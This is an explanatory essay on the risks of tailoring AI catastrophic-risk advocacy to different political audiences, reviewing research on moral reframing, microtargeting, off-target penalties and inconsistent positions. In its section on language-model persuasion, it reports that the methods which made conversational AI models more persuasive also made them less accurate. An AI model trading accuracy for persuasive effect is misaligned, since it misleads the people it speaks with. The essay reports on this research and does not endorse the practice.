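# The costs of tailoring AI risk messages to different audiences

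## Why AI risk messages are tailored, and how tailoring can backfire

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or comparable harm. Campaigners against this risk speak to audiences with very different political values, and often give each audience different reasons for the same policy. This can win support that a single message would not, but campaigners can also lose credibility or allies once the audiences learn what the others heard.

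Suppose an advocate in the United States supports a rule requiring developers of the largest AI models to undergo an annual safety audit by an outside firm. (California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 contained such a requirement, according to the essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*.) The advocate tells a progressive that a handful of very rich companies are experimenting on everybody else and should not be allowed to audit themselves. With a conservative churchgoer, the advocate talks about children who confide in chatbots and engineers who hope to build something greater than the human mind. The advocate tells a defense official that a foreign government could steal a poorly secured model, or that terrorists could use one to plan an attack with a pathogen.

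The rule is the same in all three conversations, but the problem, the party to blame and the value at stake differ. Together these elements make up the frame, the way a message presents an issue. The advocate may raise their own main worry, that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, late in each conversation or not at all.

Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders have expressed that worry publicly, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They signed a one-sentence statement, published in May 2023 by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a YouGov poll that July, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the sentence, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But people who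 agree with a sentence in a survey may not call a senator about a bill, and advocates tailor their messages largely to turn agreement into action.

AI safety advocates are the people and organizations that press companies and governments to reduce such risks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a community in the San Francisco Bay Area that focuses on the possibility of human extinction, and groups that now recruit video makers to spread the warning. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts AI safety as one of six camps in US politics, alongside AI ethics, the tech right, two kinds of populists and the pragmatists. Because safety advocates are only one of these camps, they need votes from people who became interested in AI for other reasons.

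Much of the money and many of the staff in AI safety come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Some effective altruists concluded that preventing human extinction is among the best ways to do this, because so many future lives depend on it. Advocates with this background have a reason to tailor their messages, since most voters are unfamiliar with arguments based on probabilities and future generations. But if they use a more familiar argument, opponents can portray it as a cover for the EA one.

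Some people sincerely believe each of the reasons in the example. For *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf interviewed and quoted people on the American right who had turned against the AI industry in 2025, many of them over a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted to save a law that protects children. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, objected that the ban violated states' rights. Joe Allen, who works on Steve Bannon's podcast, called the creation of a godlike machine blasphemous. Each may have been giving their own reason rather than tailoring a message. Tailoring begins when one speaker or organization surveys such reasons and chooses which to give each audience.

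### What can differ between audiences

Communicators can tailor a message by changing its emphasis, the reason given, the claim or policy itself, or the visible messenger or sponsor.

Emphasis is the easiest form of tailoring to defend. The advocate believes several things about AI and puts different ones first for different audiences. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that urges caution, told Woolf that the concerns fall into "two big buckets", acute harms and existential threats, and an advocate can open with either. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against opening with extinction. If the progressive and the churchgoer later compare what they heard, the advocate can show both of them the full list of concerns and stand by all of it. Emphasis still has consequences. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports an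 old fear among AI safety advocates that attention to everyday concerns would push existential risk out of potential legislation altogether.

Changing the reason given for a policy is riskier. In moral reframing, an advocate argues for a policy from values the audience already holds instead of the advocate's own. For example, a secular advocate might tell a congregation that humans bear the image of God, an argument a Christian advocate could make from personal belief. If audiences compare what they were told, they can ask which of the reasons the advocate believes, and it may turn out that none of them is the advocate's main reason. The advocate can reasonably reply that a policy may deserve support on several grounds, but this explanation works much better if it is given before anyone asks.

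Changing the claim or the policy between audiences is harder to defend. Suppose the advocate tells the churchgoer that the audit rule leaves Texas free to protect children as it likes, and tells a business-minded official that the rule will replace the laws of fifty states. Whatever the advocate's motives, the two statements cannot both be true of one bill, so at least one listener has given support based on a false understanding.

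Campaigns can also choose a different messenger for each audience and keep the words the same. If a pastor speaks to the church and a retired general to the Pentagon, few listeners would feel cheated. garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, recommends supporting partisan voices on both sides because many of the biggest audiences are partisan. *The current AI strategic landscape* also calls for a movement for everyone, but expresses "zero interest in pretending to be conservative" and prefers to let each camp speak for itself. Tailoring the messenger can backfire when the pastor and the general have the same sponsor and their listeners don't know it. At the extreme this is astroturf, a campaign that looks like spontaneous citizen action while an undisclosed or played-down sponsor organizes and funds it. Listeners can't detect the sponsor from the message, so they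 learn of it from a journalist or an opponent. They may then doubt everything the messenger told them, including the parts that were true.

This order reflects how hard each change is to defend in an argument, which may not match how much an audience punishes it. A voter may never notice a contradiction between two policy papers but still resent a single borrowed Bible verse.

### The evidence that tailoring persuades

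*From Gulf to Bridge* (Feinberg and Willer, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on changing the reason given for a policy. They draw on moral foundations theory, a body of survey research in which liberals endorse care and fairness more strongly than conservatives do, while conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. In four experiments, some participants read a short article that used their own side's values to argue for a policy their side tends to oppose. Others read the usual argument for the policy or a neutral text.

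| Policy | Audience | Reframed argument | Compared with | Gain in support (5-point scale) | Full sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Conservatives | Purity: uninsured people mean more disease | Fairness argument | 0.38 | 258 |
| High military spending | Liberals | Fairness: the military helps the poor to rise | Loyalty and authority argument | 0.52 | 306 |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty: same-sex couples are patriotic Americans | Fairness argument | 0.58 | 261 |
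| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | The same loyalty argument | Neutral article on skiing | 0.52 | 261 |
| English as official language | Liberals | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | Neutral article on neckties | 0.42 | 278 |

These gains amount to roughly a tenth to a seventh of the scale's full range, which is a lot for one page of text. But each participant read only one version, and the experiments measured support for the policy, not opinions of the person arguing for it. They therefore could not show how people react when they learn what an advocate told a different audience. For example, the purity article argued for universal health care by describing the uninsured as unclean, infected and diseased, and an advocate who used it would not want a progressive audience to hear it.

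Few people reframe without prompting. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and offered them a chance at a bonus if they succeeded. Only 9% appealed to distinctively conservative values, while 34% contradicted them. Conservatives who wrote for liberals did no better. When shown finished articles, most people in both groups could identify the reframed one as more persuasive. Among the liberals who identified it, 20% said they would not use it, perhaps because it rested on values they did not share. Willer told Stanford News (2015) that moral reframing "is not intuitive to people", which helps explain why organizations with communications staff tend to be the ones that do it.

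Later tests gave more mixed results. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 Americans brief arguments on nine moral issues and measured the change in their opinions on a scale from −100 to 100. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity moved conservatives (up 4.5 points, against a fall of 3.5 in a control group) but not liberals. Arguments from care and fairness moved conservatives by 5.7 points and liberals by 5.6. AI was not among the nine issues, but if the result holds for AI, an advocate who talks about protecting people from harm may not need a separate version for conservatives. One of the few tests that did concern AI, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, used appeals to different moral foundations to try to raise support for AI in health care. The appeals shifted liberals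 but not conservatives.

Campaigns can also tailor by choosing among finished ads, an approach that Tappin, Wittenberg, Hewitt, Berinsky and Rand (2023) studied in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. According to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they tested ads about two policies, an immigration bill called the US Citizenship Act of 2021 and a universal basic income. More than 23,000 people either watched one of many video ads or, as a control group, received only basic information. The researchers used the results to train a statistical model to predict which ad would work best on whom. In a second phase, with over 5,000 people, they compared the model's choices with a random ad and with the single ad that had done best overall.

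Choosing ads by one characteristic of the viewer, such as party, could move support 70% more than showing everyone the best single ad. Using up to four characteristics added nothing. The 70% is relative, so if the best single ad moves support by three points, the targeted one moves it by about five. The benefit varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller still in a further experiment on a less common campaign situation, so we can't use these results to predict what targeting would gain for an AI audit rule.

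AI language models have since made it cheap to write a separate message for every reader, but this extra precision has mostly added little persuasive effect. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages on four issues, using up to nine facts about each reader. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. On sanctions against China, the tailored messages did clearly worse, at 7.29 points against 11.94. One explanation Hackenburg and Margetts offer is that the model wrote for a stereotype of the reader.

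A much larger experiment, with 76,977 British adults and 19 models, supports this finding. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), giving models personal information about the user increased their persuasive effect by 0.43 points. Models told to use moral reframing persuaded less than models told only to be as persuasive as they could, while instructions to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. However, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 outdid human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person.

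The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use different baselines. Feinberg and Willer mostly compared an argument reframed to fit the audience's values with one built on the opposing side's values. The language-model studies compared a tailored message with a strong general one. Tailoring therefore helps most when an advocate's usual message suits only people like the advocate, as may well be true of an effective altruist speaking at a county Republican meeting. An advocate who already has a good general message gains a point or two at best, and a fairly small drawback could cancel that.

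### Four ways it can go wrong

Most simply, tailoring can backfire when a clip or leaked memo reaches people it wasn't made for. This happens routinely online, and scholars call the merging of audiences context collapse. A phrase that signals to churchgoers that the speaker is one of them signals the opposite to a progressive, and voters can penalize an appeal aimed at another group. The intended audience may be more forgiving. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that political ads matched to viewers' personalities kept a persuasive advantage even when they carried warnings.

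Inconsistent messages backfire only when someone compares them. If the reasons or promises conflict, listeners cannot tell which the advocate will act on, so it is sensible to discount both. Legislators have a particular reason to care, because if they repeat an advocate's promise in public, they have to answer for it later.

Critics can charge advocates with opportunism, or saying whatever an audience wants to hear to reach a goal they already had. This charge can persuade people even when every statement is true and consistent, because an opponent only has to show that the goal came before the reason. AI safety groups are vulnerable to it because many of them feared extinction and took EA money before they began to talk about children or jobs. A harsher version accuses a campaign of a bait-and-switch, in which it wins support with one concern and then uses that support for another.

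Tailoring can strain a coalition even without a leak or a hostile critic. Different appeals recruit people who share a complaint but not policies, priorities or values. Frame bridging, which presents their separate concerns as parts of one problem, can hold them together while they are opposing something, but their disagreements surface when somebody has to draft a bill. The audit rule, for example, must specify who may read the auditor's findings, which the progressive wants published and the defense official wants classified.

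## What voters do when they see a message meant for someone else

Political scientists have studied off-target audiences mostly with invented candidates. They write an appeal to one group, show it to people inside and outside that group, and compare their ratings of the candidate with those from people who read a general appeal. The comparison shows how much the candidate gains within the group and loses outside it. In the best-known of these experiments, the losses were larger than the gains and much more consistent.

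### Appeals to one group

*When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2011) describes an experiment within a national survey of 2,500 Americans in October 2010. Respondents read about Williams, a fictional candidate for the House of Representatives. The experiment randomly varied his party, Democratic or Republican, and the group he had vowed to "work hard on behalf of": the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. Respondents then rated how likely they would be to vote for him, from 0 to 100. About a third answered "not sure", and the analysis leaves them out.

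The general appeal was a vow to the middle class, because up to 86% of Americans place themselves in it or just above or below it. Williams scored near the middle of the scale with that vow, whichever party he belonged to. He scored about 30 with vows to Latinos or unions, and the vow to religious conservatives earned him 40.5 as a Republican and 23.4 as a Democrat.

These averages combine people inside and outside each group. In a regression that separates them, outsiders rated Williams 18 to 36 points lower for a vow to work for the narrow group than for a vow to work for the middle class, depending on the group and on Williams's party. Insiders clearly preferred the narrow vow in only one of the six combinations of party and group. Born-again Christians rated a Republican who vowed to work for religious conservatives more than 20 points higher than one who vowed to work for the middle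 class. Union members and Latinos did not clearly prefer a candidate of either party who vowed to work for their own group.

When the Democrat made the same vow, he lost more support among outsiders than any other candidate did and gained none among born-again Christians, perhaps because they took it for "cheap talk". A secular advocate from San Francisco who borrows a pastor's arguments could face a similar problem, and would probably gain more by finding a pastor to make them than by improving the wording.

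Later experiments had similar results. In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, Hersh and Schaffner (2013) concluded that voters rarely prefer a targeted appeal to a general one, and that "mistargeted" voters penalize the candidate enough to cancel the gains from targeting. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note*, non-Latinos who saw a pledge to represent Latinos rated the candidate, Williams, about 25 points lower than those who saw a pledge to represent the middle class. Latinos rated him about the same either way.

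Hersh and Schaffner offer two explanations for the penalty in their draft. Outsiders may treat the vow as a clue to the policies the candidate would support, or they may conclude that the candidate would put the group's concerns ahead of theirs. The second explanation matters for AI advocates because a religious argument for an audit rule involves no promise to favor churchgoers over others. If outsiders mainly resent being placed second, such an argument should draw a smaller penalty than Williams's vow did.

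But some speakers lost support without promising anything. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, reviews an experiment by Flores and Coppock that compared identical campaign ads in Spanish and English. The Spanish versions raised support among bilingual viewers and lowered it among people who spoke only English. The review also covers an experiment by Ostfeld, in which White Democrats became less supportive of their party's politicians when they learned about the party's outreach to Latinos. Attitudes to immigrants or to Spanish may explain part of both results, but they can't explain the whole pattern, since Williams lost about as much support among people outside the group he was courting when that group was unions as when it was Latinos.

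An experiment by Peterson and Simonovits, also in Druckman's review, comes closer to what an advocate does. A candidate took a position on taxes and justified it by appealing to fairness. The justification did little to raise support among people who already agreed with the position, and it reduced support among those who disagreed, beyond any effect of the position itself.

### Mixed messages, and messages that fit too well

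Most voters hear more than one message from a campaign, and a single sentence about Williams cannot show how they combine them. Kang (2024), in *The Effects of Targeted Campaign Messages on Candidate Evaluations*, used a more realistic setting. In this experiment, 1,137 US adults evaluated a fictional Senate candidate after seeing various sets of messages based on a real campaign's e-mails and television ads. E-mail usually goes to supporters and television to nearly everyone, so some sets included material meant for other voters.

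People judged the same candidate differently depending on the set they saw, and mistargeting could help the candidate as well as hurt, so Hersh and Schaffner's penalty does not always apply. A message meant for someone else can contain something the reader likes. For example, a progressive who comes across an AI warning written for conservative parents may agree with everything it says about chatbots and children, and may even be pleased to find conservatives on the same side.

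Messages can also put off the people they were written for. In summer 2021, Gahn (2024), in *How Much Tailoring Is too Much?*, asked a representative sample of 3,217 German voters to rate campaign messages that matched their characteristics to varying degrees. Voters liked moderately tailored messages and disliked highly tailored ones. The reaction was strongest among men who saw ads tailored to their gender. Voters reacted the same way whether the message openly acknowledged its use of personal data or simply fitted them unusually well.

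*How much targeting is 'too much'?*, an earlier conference summary by Gahn, locates the turning point more exactly. Matching a message to one characteristic improved ratings, but a high degree of targeting pushed them below those for an untargeted message. Gahn thinks voters recognize the technique at that point and punish the party for it. By this account, an AI warning addressed to Christians could do well, while one addressed to Christian mothers of teenage sons in rural Texas might do worse than a warning to the general public.

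This fits the ad experiments by Tappin and colleagues, in which matching on more than one characteristic added nothing to persuasion. There, the unnecessary precision wasted effort, whereas here it loses goodwill. Campaigns may seldom target that precisely in practice. Gahn's *Debunking the Myth of Targeted Political Advertising* examined all the Facebook and Instagram ads that German parties and their top candidates ran in the 2021 election, and found that the parties often chose broad audiences and didn't adapt the content to them.

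### Reasons to expect a smaller penalty

Other experiments found better results for tailoring than Williams did. Christiani and Muhammad tested how about 400 Black Americans responded to a White politician's explicit appeals to Black voters. They expected the appeals to look like pandering unless a Black leader endorsed the politician, but the appeals raised support even without an endorsement. The experiment measured only the intended audience, so it doesn't show how much support the appeals might lose among other voters.

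Voters also sometimes accept appeals to values they wouldn't expect from the speaker. Druckman cites work by Doherty in which candidates, such as Democrats who appealed to traditional morality, won support with values that didn't necessarily match their constituents'. In research by Endres on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign, Democrats and independents who received a message on an issue where they agreed with Romney became more likely to vote for him or to stay home. Republicans who received a message they disagreed with became somewhat more likely to stay home. The effect in Endres's research depended on whether readers agreed with the position, which their group may not determine.

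A stronger objection concerns how people respond to unwelcome policy arguments. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reports three large experiments on whether evidence against people's views makes them hold those views more firmly. In the first, 2,122 Americans saw evidence that gun control works, evidence that it doesn't, or no information. The experiment took place in June 2016, shortly after the mass shooting in Orlando, when a backlash seemed especially likely. On average, neither supporters nor opponents of gun control moved away from the evidence. The other two experiments, on different issues, found no backlash either.

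As Guess and Coppock acknowledge, an average can hide some individuals who did react that way. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an off-target argument for a policy commonly turns people against it. The disagreement with Hersh and Schaffner is smaller than it first appears, because Guess and Coppock's experiment measured opinions on guns, while Hersh and Schaffner's measured willingness to vote for Williams. People can think less of a speaker without changing their minds about the speaker's subject. An off-target message might therefore damage an AI safety group's reputation but leave support for its audit rule almost intact.

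Evidence from real campaigns supports a penalty but also suggests a way to avoid it. Cameron Shelton, an economist at Claremont McKenna College, linked 5.68 million television ads from the 2012 and 2016 federal elections to the results. According to the college's *Professor Cameron Shelton research finds that campaign ads confirm biases*, an ad made viewers from the candidate's own party more likely to vote and to support the party's candidates. It also pushed viewers from the other party towards their own side. These effects, which Shelton calls mobilization and backlash, roughly offset each other, so a party gains very little from showing an ad to a politically balanced audience.

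Shelton takes this as an argument for targeting, because a campaign that reaches only its own side can mobilize supporters without provoking a backlash. The argument holds as long as the message stays with its audience. If an advocate's speech to a conservative conference ends up on YouTube, it can reach people on both sides, as a television ad does, and provoke the same backlash.

Donations in the 2016 presidential race showed a similar reaction. Heersink, Peterson and Peterson found that campaign visits by Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton increased donations to both the visitor and the opponent, and that a Trump visit raised more money for Clinton than for Trump. The effects were too small to change the election, but they show that people outside the target audience donated in response to a campaign event, which survey ratings can't establish.

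Shelton's findings are compatible with Guess and Coppock's if party identity drives the backlash. A campaign ad reminds viewers which side they are on, while a graph about gun deaths may not. If so, an AI warning that sounds Republican would provoke more backlash among Democrats than one that only uses an argument Republicans like.

### A penalty for the method

People may also object to how a campaign tries to reach them, regardless of what it tells them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, studied this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that held a different position on it and wanted to contact people. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign aimed to inform or to persuade, and whether it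 used human campaigners or an AI chatbot.

The table gives the average effect of each choice on scales from 1 to 7.

| Reaction | Persuading instead of informing, US / UK | AI instead of a human, US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (not significant) / −0.23 | 0.02 / −0.03 (neither significant) |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
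| Perceived positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |

An open attempt to persuade mainly made people feel that their freedom to hold their own opinion was under threat. The chatbot had less effect on that feeling but damaged the organization's reputation more, by about half a point. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the two penalties to reinforce each other. In the United States they found no sign of this, and in Britain the combined penalty was smaller than the sum of the two on four of the six measures.

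Participants judged an encounter they had only read about, with the method fully disclosed, much as a voter might learn about a campaign's chatbot from a news story. Their judgments are weaker evidence of how someone would react after talking to the chatbot and finding it useful. Willingness to take part was the only reaction that the chatbot left unchanged in both countries.

The more risky people considered AI in general, the more they penalized the organization for using the chatbot. In both countries, the coefficients imply a penalty of about 0.8 points among people at the top of the risk scale, compared with about 0.5 for the average participant. If an AI safety group used AI to write and deliver its tailored warnings, the people who already share its concern would therefore penalize it most. The group would also lose support among the people it targeted, whereas Williams's vows lost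 him support mainly among people he wasn't targeting.

### How much exposure cancels the gain

The experiments suggest a simple sum. Let t be the share of the public in the targeted group, and g the number of points the speaker gains there over a general message. Let q be the share of everyone else who sees the tailored message, and h the number of points the speaker loses with each of them. The net effect on average support is:

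t × g − q × (1 − t) × h

Tailoring stops paying when q exceeds (t × g) / ((1 − t) × h).

As a purely illustrative example, a message aimed at 30% of the public might gain 4 points of support among them and lose 6 points among outsiders who see it. The gain adds 1.2 points to average support. If all the outsiders saw the message, the loss would be 4.2 points. The message therefore lowers average support if more than about 29% of outsiders see it (1.2 divided by 4.2). With a gain of only 2 points, which is closer to what an advocate with a good general message could expect, that threshold falls to about 14%.

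Hersh and Schaffner's regression gives real values for g and h, and their sample gives t, since 32% identified as born-again Christians, 7% as Hispanic and 7% as current union members. The results below come from adding the relevant coefficients.

| Candidate and group | t | g | h | Exposure at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, religious conservatives | 32% | 22.6 | 29.8 | 36% |
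| Republican, Latinos | 7% | 17.5 | 22.2 | 6% |
| Democrat, unions | 7% | 6.4 | 18.3 | 3% |
| Democrat, Latinos | 7% | 0.0 | 19.1 | 0% |
| Democrat, religious conservatives | 32% | −9.7 | 35.9 | Never pays |
| Republican, unions | 7% | −13.4 | 21.6 | Never pays |

Only the gain in the first row is clearly different from zero, so that row is more reliable, and the thresholds of 6% and 3% are little more than guesses. The vow to religious conservatives would raise the Republican's average rating by about 7 points if no outsider heard it and lower it by about 13 if every outsider did. The size of the group also matters a lot, since an appeal to 7% of the public has to stay almost completely private even when it works very well.

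Political activists reacted differently. Hersh and Schaffner ran the regression separately for people who had attended a political meeting, put up a sign, worked for a campaign or donated. Among these activists, the Republican's vow gained about 38 points with born-again Christians and lost about 19 with the others. If the share of born-again Christians is the same among activists as in the whole sample, the threshold rises to 97%, so the vow would gain more support than it lost even if nearly all the activists who aren't born-again heard it. For a campaign that needs a few thousand people to telephone their senators, activists' reactions may matter more than the average voter's. However, the experiment measured only how activists would vote, not whether they would call.

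The value of h is probably too high for most real campaigns. Outsiders in the experiment read the narrow vow instead of the middle-class one, and the only other thing they knew about Williams was his party. A voter who sees a clip made for churchgoers has often heard other things from the same speaker. If that familiarity halved the loss and left the gain unchanged, the threshold in the first row would double to 71%. But familiarity would probably shrink the gain too. If both shrank by the same proportion, the threshold would not change, because it depends only on their ratio.

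The formula also assumes that the outsiders who see the message are a random selection. An opponent who circulates a clip will send it to the people most likely to dislike it, so the first few thousand views may do far more harm than the formula predicts. The formula also gives everyone's opinion equal weight. If a campaign needs the votes of three Republican senators and values support among conservatives twice as much as support elsewhere, the illustrative threshold rises from 29% to 57%. If its donors and volunteers are mostly progressives who would see the same clip, the threshold falls.

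Even a message sent privately reaches some people it wasn't meant for, because campaigns misjudge who people are. Hersh estimated that 25% of the people whom campaigns target as Latino do not identify as Latino, according to Yale Alumni Magazine. A campaign database listed Hersh himself as an unmarried Protestant, though he is married and Jewish. If a quarter of recipients are misclassified and a message loses 25 points among them, it has to gain more than 8 points among the rest to break even, but the Latino pledge gained roughly zero.

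### From candidates to AI risk

These numbers come mostly from candidates, who differ from causes in ways that affect h. Voters must choose one candidate over another, and a representative who works hard for one group has less time for the rest. An audit rule for AI developers applies to everyone, and a progressive who dislikes the religious argument for it can support the rule for other reasons. This suggests that the policy would face a smaller penalty than Williams did.

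Causes can have this problem too. Druckman describes an experiment by Bonilla and Tillery in which messages tying the Black Lives Matter movement to Black feminists or LGBTQ+ people made Black Americans overall, and Black men in particular, less willing to mobilize. Emphasizing some members of a coalition reduced support among other members, even though they all shared the same broad cause.

Voters also know less about an AI safety organization than about a Democrat or a Republican. Hersh and Schaffner suspect that union members and born-again Christians had already learned most of what they wanted to know from party labels, and that the vow therefore added little. An unfamiliar nonprofit has no such label, so its first message may shape opinion more strongly, both among its intended audience and among anyone else who sees it.

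Experiments on AI risk have so far not tested how voters react to a message meant for someone else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people before and after a book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026, and measured how their views of the risk shifted. Everyone heard the same talk, so no one heard a message meant for a different audience.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that left out existential risk. The passages differed in argument and style, but none was written for one political or religious group, and AI experts' reactions are a poor guide to how voters would react.

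There seems to be no published experiment in which voters saw an AI warning written for another audience. A test could give some progressives a general warning, others a warning written for a conservative church, and a third group both. It would have to measure support for the audit rule separately from trust in the organization, because the results on guns and on Williams suggest that a message meant for someone else could reduce trust without changing support.

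## What audiences do when a speaker's reasons or positions conflict

People who see a message meant for another audience may dislike it, and those who see two can also check whether the messages agree. They may find that the advocate gave different reasons for one policy or backed different policies before different audiences. Critics often treat these as the same. Giving several reasons for one policy need not mislead anyone, but an advocate who promises a progressive that audit findings will be public and a defense official that they will be secret is bound to mislead one of them.

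Some conflicts are less obvious because the policies are compatible and only the reasons for them conflict. Suppose the advocate tells security officials that the United States should guard its technology because China will cheat on any agreement, and tells a peace group that the United States should negotiate with China because an agreement would make everyone safer. The country could do both, but an agreement that China was certain to break would do little for anyone's safety.

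### Leaders who change their minds

Researchers have mostly studied inconsistency in politicians who change position over time. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, proposed that people treat a moral stance as a firmer commitment than a practical one, and ran 15 studies on what happens when leaders abandon a moral stance. Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, describes a typical study. Nearly 800 people recruited online read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage for either a practical reason, such as the cost of changing the system, or a moral one, such as justice. They rated the politician before and after learning that he or she had changed position.

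When politicians changed position, participants judged those who had started from a moral reason to be more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had started from a practical one, but no more courageous. Even participants who agreed with the new position still saw hypocrisy, though slightly less. Kreps and colleagues found the same pattern with business leaders and with mock attack ads. The effect was modest, and some of the 15 studies found no significant difference, so the conclusion depends on a combined analysis of nearly 6,000 participants.

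Kreps told Adams, a writer for the University of Utah, that leaders who take a moral stance "look inspiring and persuasive at first" but end up looking worse if they change their minds. Moral reframing gives advocates moral reasons for their positions, so it may expose them to the same risk. An advocate who tells a congregation that building a superhuman machine is blasphemous will struggle to endorse a bill that licenses such machines, even if the license is strict. Endorsing the bill would be easier if the advocate had objected that nobody had tested the machines.

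When leaders in the experiments attributed their change of position to a transformative experience, such as time spent with a death row inmate, participants still called them hypocritical but also found them more courageous. Citing circumstances beyond their control also helped the leaders, though less.

Other research finds further limits on the penalty. *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?* reports two survey experiments in which the penalty varied by issue and shrank over time. Gooch (2022) notes from earlier work that the public does not punish politicians for moving towards its own view. This seems to contradict Kreps and colleagues, but people can think a politician is a hypocrite and still welcome the politician's vote. Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling also found that candidates lose support when they switch, and their work suggests that fear of being called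 flip-floppers can keep legislators from compromising.

An advocate who contradicts themself within a week has almost none of these excuses, because no time has passed and no event has intervened. Listeners can't conclude that the advocate has moved to their side either, since the other audience could conclude the same. The penalty is probably larger than for an ordinary change of mind, although these experiments didn't measure it. It arises only if somebody hears both statements.

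### Parties that appeal to everyone

Election results suggest that inconsistent impressions can be an advantage. *Everything to Everyone* (Somer-Topcu, 2014) found that parties in nine Western European democracies gained votes when they tried to attract voters with diverse preferences, often by tailoring their campaign message to different groups. Voter surveys suggest this was because people saw these parties as closer to their own positions.

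In survey experiments published in 2009 as *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling found that candidates' vagueness didn't repel voters and sometimes attracted them. When participants knew a candidate's party, those who shared it assumed that the vague candidate agreed with them, while those in the other party did not assume the worst. Without party labels, vagueness appealed mainly to people who were comfortable with risk or unsure of their own views.

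Vagueness probably avoids the penalty that Kreps and colleagues found because a vague promise is hard to break. If an organization calls for "responsible AI development," the churchgoer and the progressive can each fill in the details, and neither can later prove that the organization lied. They could prove it if the organization had promised both public and secret audits.

An AI safety group may benefit less from a broad message than a large party does. Bergman and Efe (2025) warn in *Ethno-Regional Parties Cannot Be Everything to Everyone* that parties representing an ethnic group or a region take an electoral risk when they diversify their issues. A group known for one cause may be in a similar position. It also has no loyal voters who will interpret its vague statements generously. A party can stay vague until election day, but a group that wants an audit rule eventually has to send a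 legislator proposed wording.

### Arguing from values the speaker does not hold

Moral reframing raises a different worry, because an advocate can support the same policy everywhere and still be insincere about the reasons. The nearest study is of speakers, not their audiences. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, asked 249 American liberals to imagine running a workshop for local conservatives on behalf of a nonprofit that promotes environmental policies. Participants chose between two nearly identical messages, one based on liberal values and the other on conservative ones.

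Most participants, 73%, chose the conservative message because they expected it to work better. Those who refused it wanted to stay true to their own beliefs. But even the participants who chose it shared some of this discomfort, since the sample as a whole felt more honest about the liberal message. If speakers feel that appealing to values they don't share compromises their integrity, listeners may well agree.

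There seems to be no published experiment in which an audience learns that a speaker doesn't hold the values behind an argument and then rates the speaker, so how audiences would react is still a guess. Research on hypocrisy gives some reason to expect leniency. London Business School's *When leaders change their minds* presents work by Daniel Effron and co-authors on leaders who say one thing and do another, and notes that some followers find the inconsistency understandable while others condemn it. A secular advocate who tells a congregation "your tradition has a reason to care about this" claims no faith and so gives listeners little to condemn, whereas an advocate who speaks as if they shared the faith takes credit for a belief they don't have.

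### Staying ahead of China and agreeing with China

In AI policy, the most important conflict is over China. Security audiences hear that the United States must stay ahead, mainly by denying China the advanced chips that developers need to train and run AI models. Audiences worried about losing control of AI hear that the two countries must agree to slow down or at least share safety rules. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, has made both arguments.

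Anthropic officials have stressed international competition in their testimony to Congress. In June 2025, Jack Clark warned a House committee in writing that without strong controls AI infrastructure could move overseas, "threatening the United States' strategic advantage" (Clark, 2025). The committee was already receptive. In the transcript, one member promoted a bill to require location checks on advanced chips and presented the Chinese model DeepSeek as "a weapon for authoritarian control" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). That December, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the one point to remember was that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

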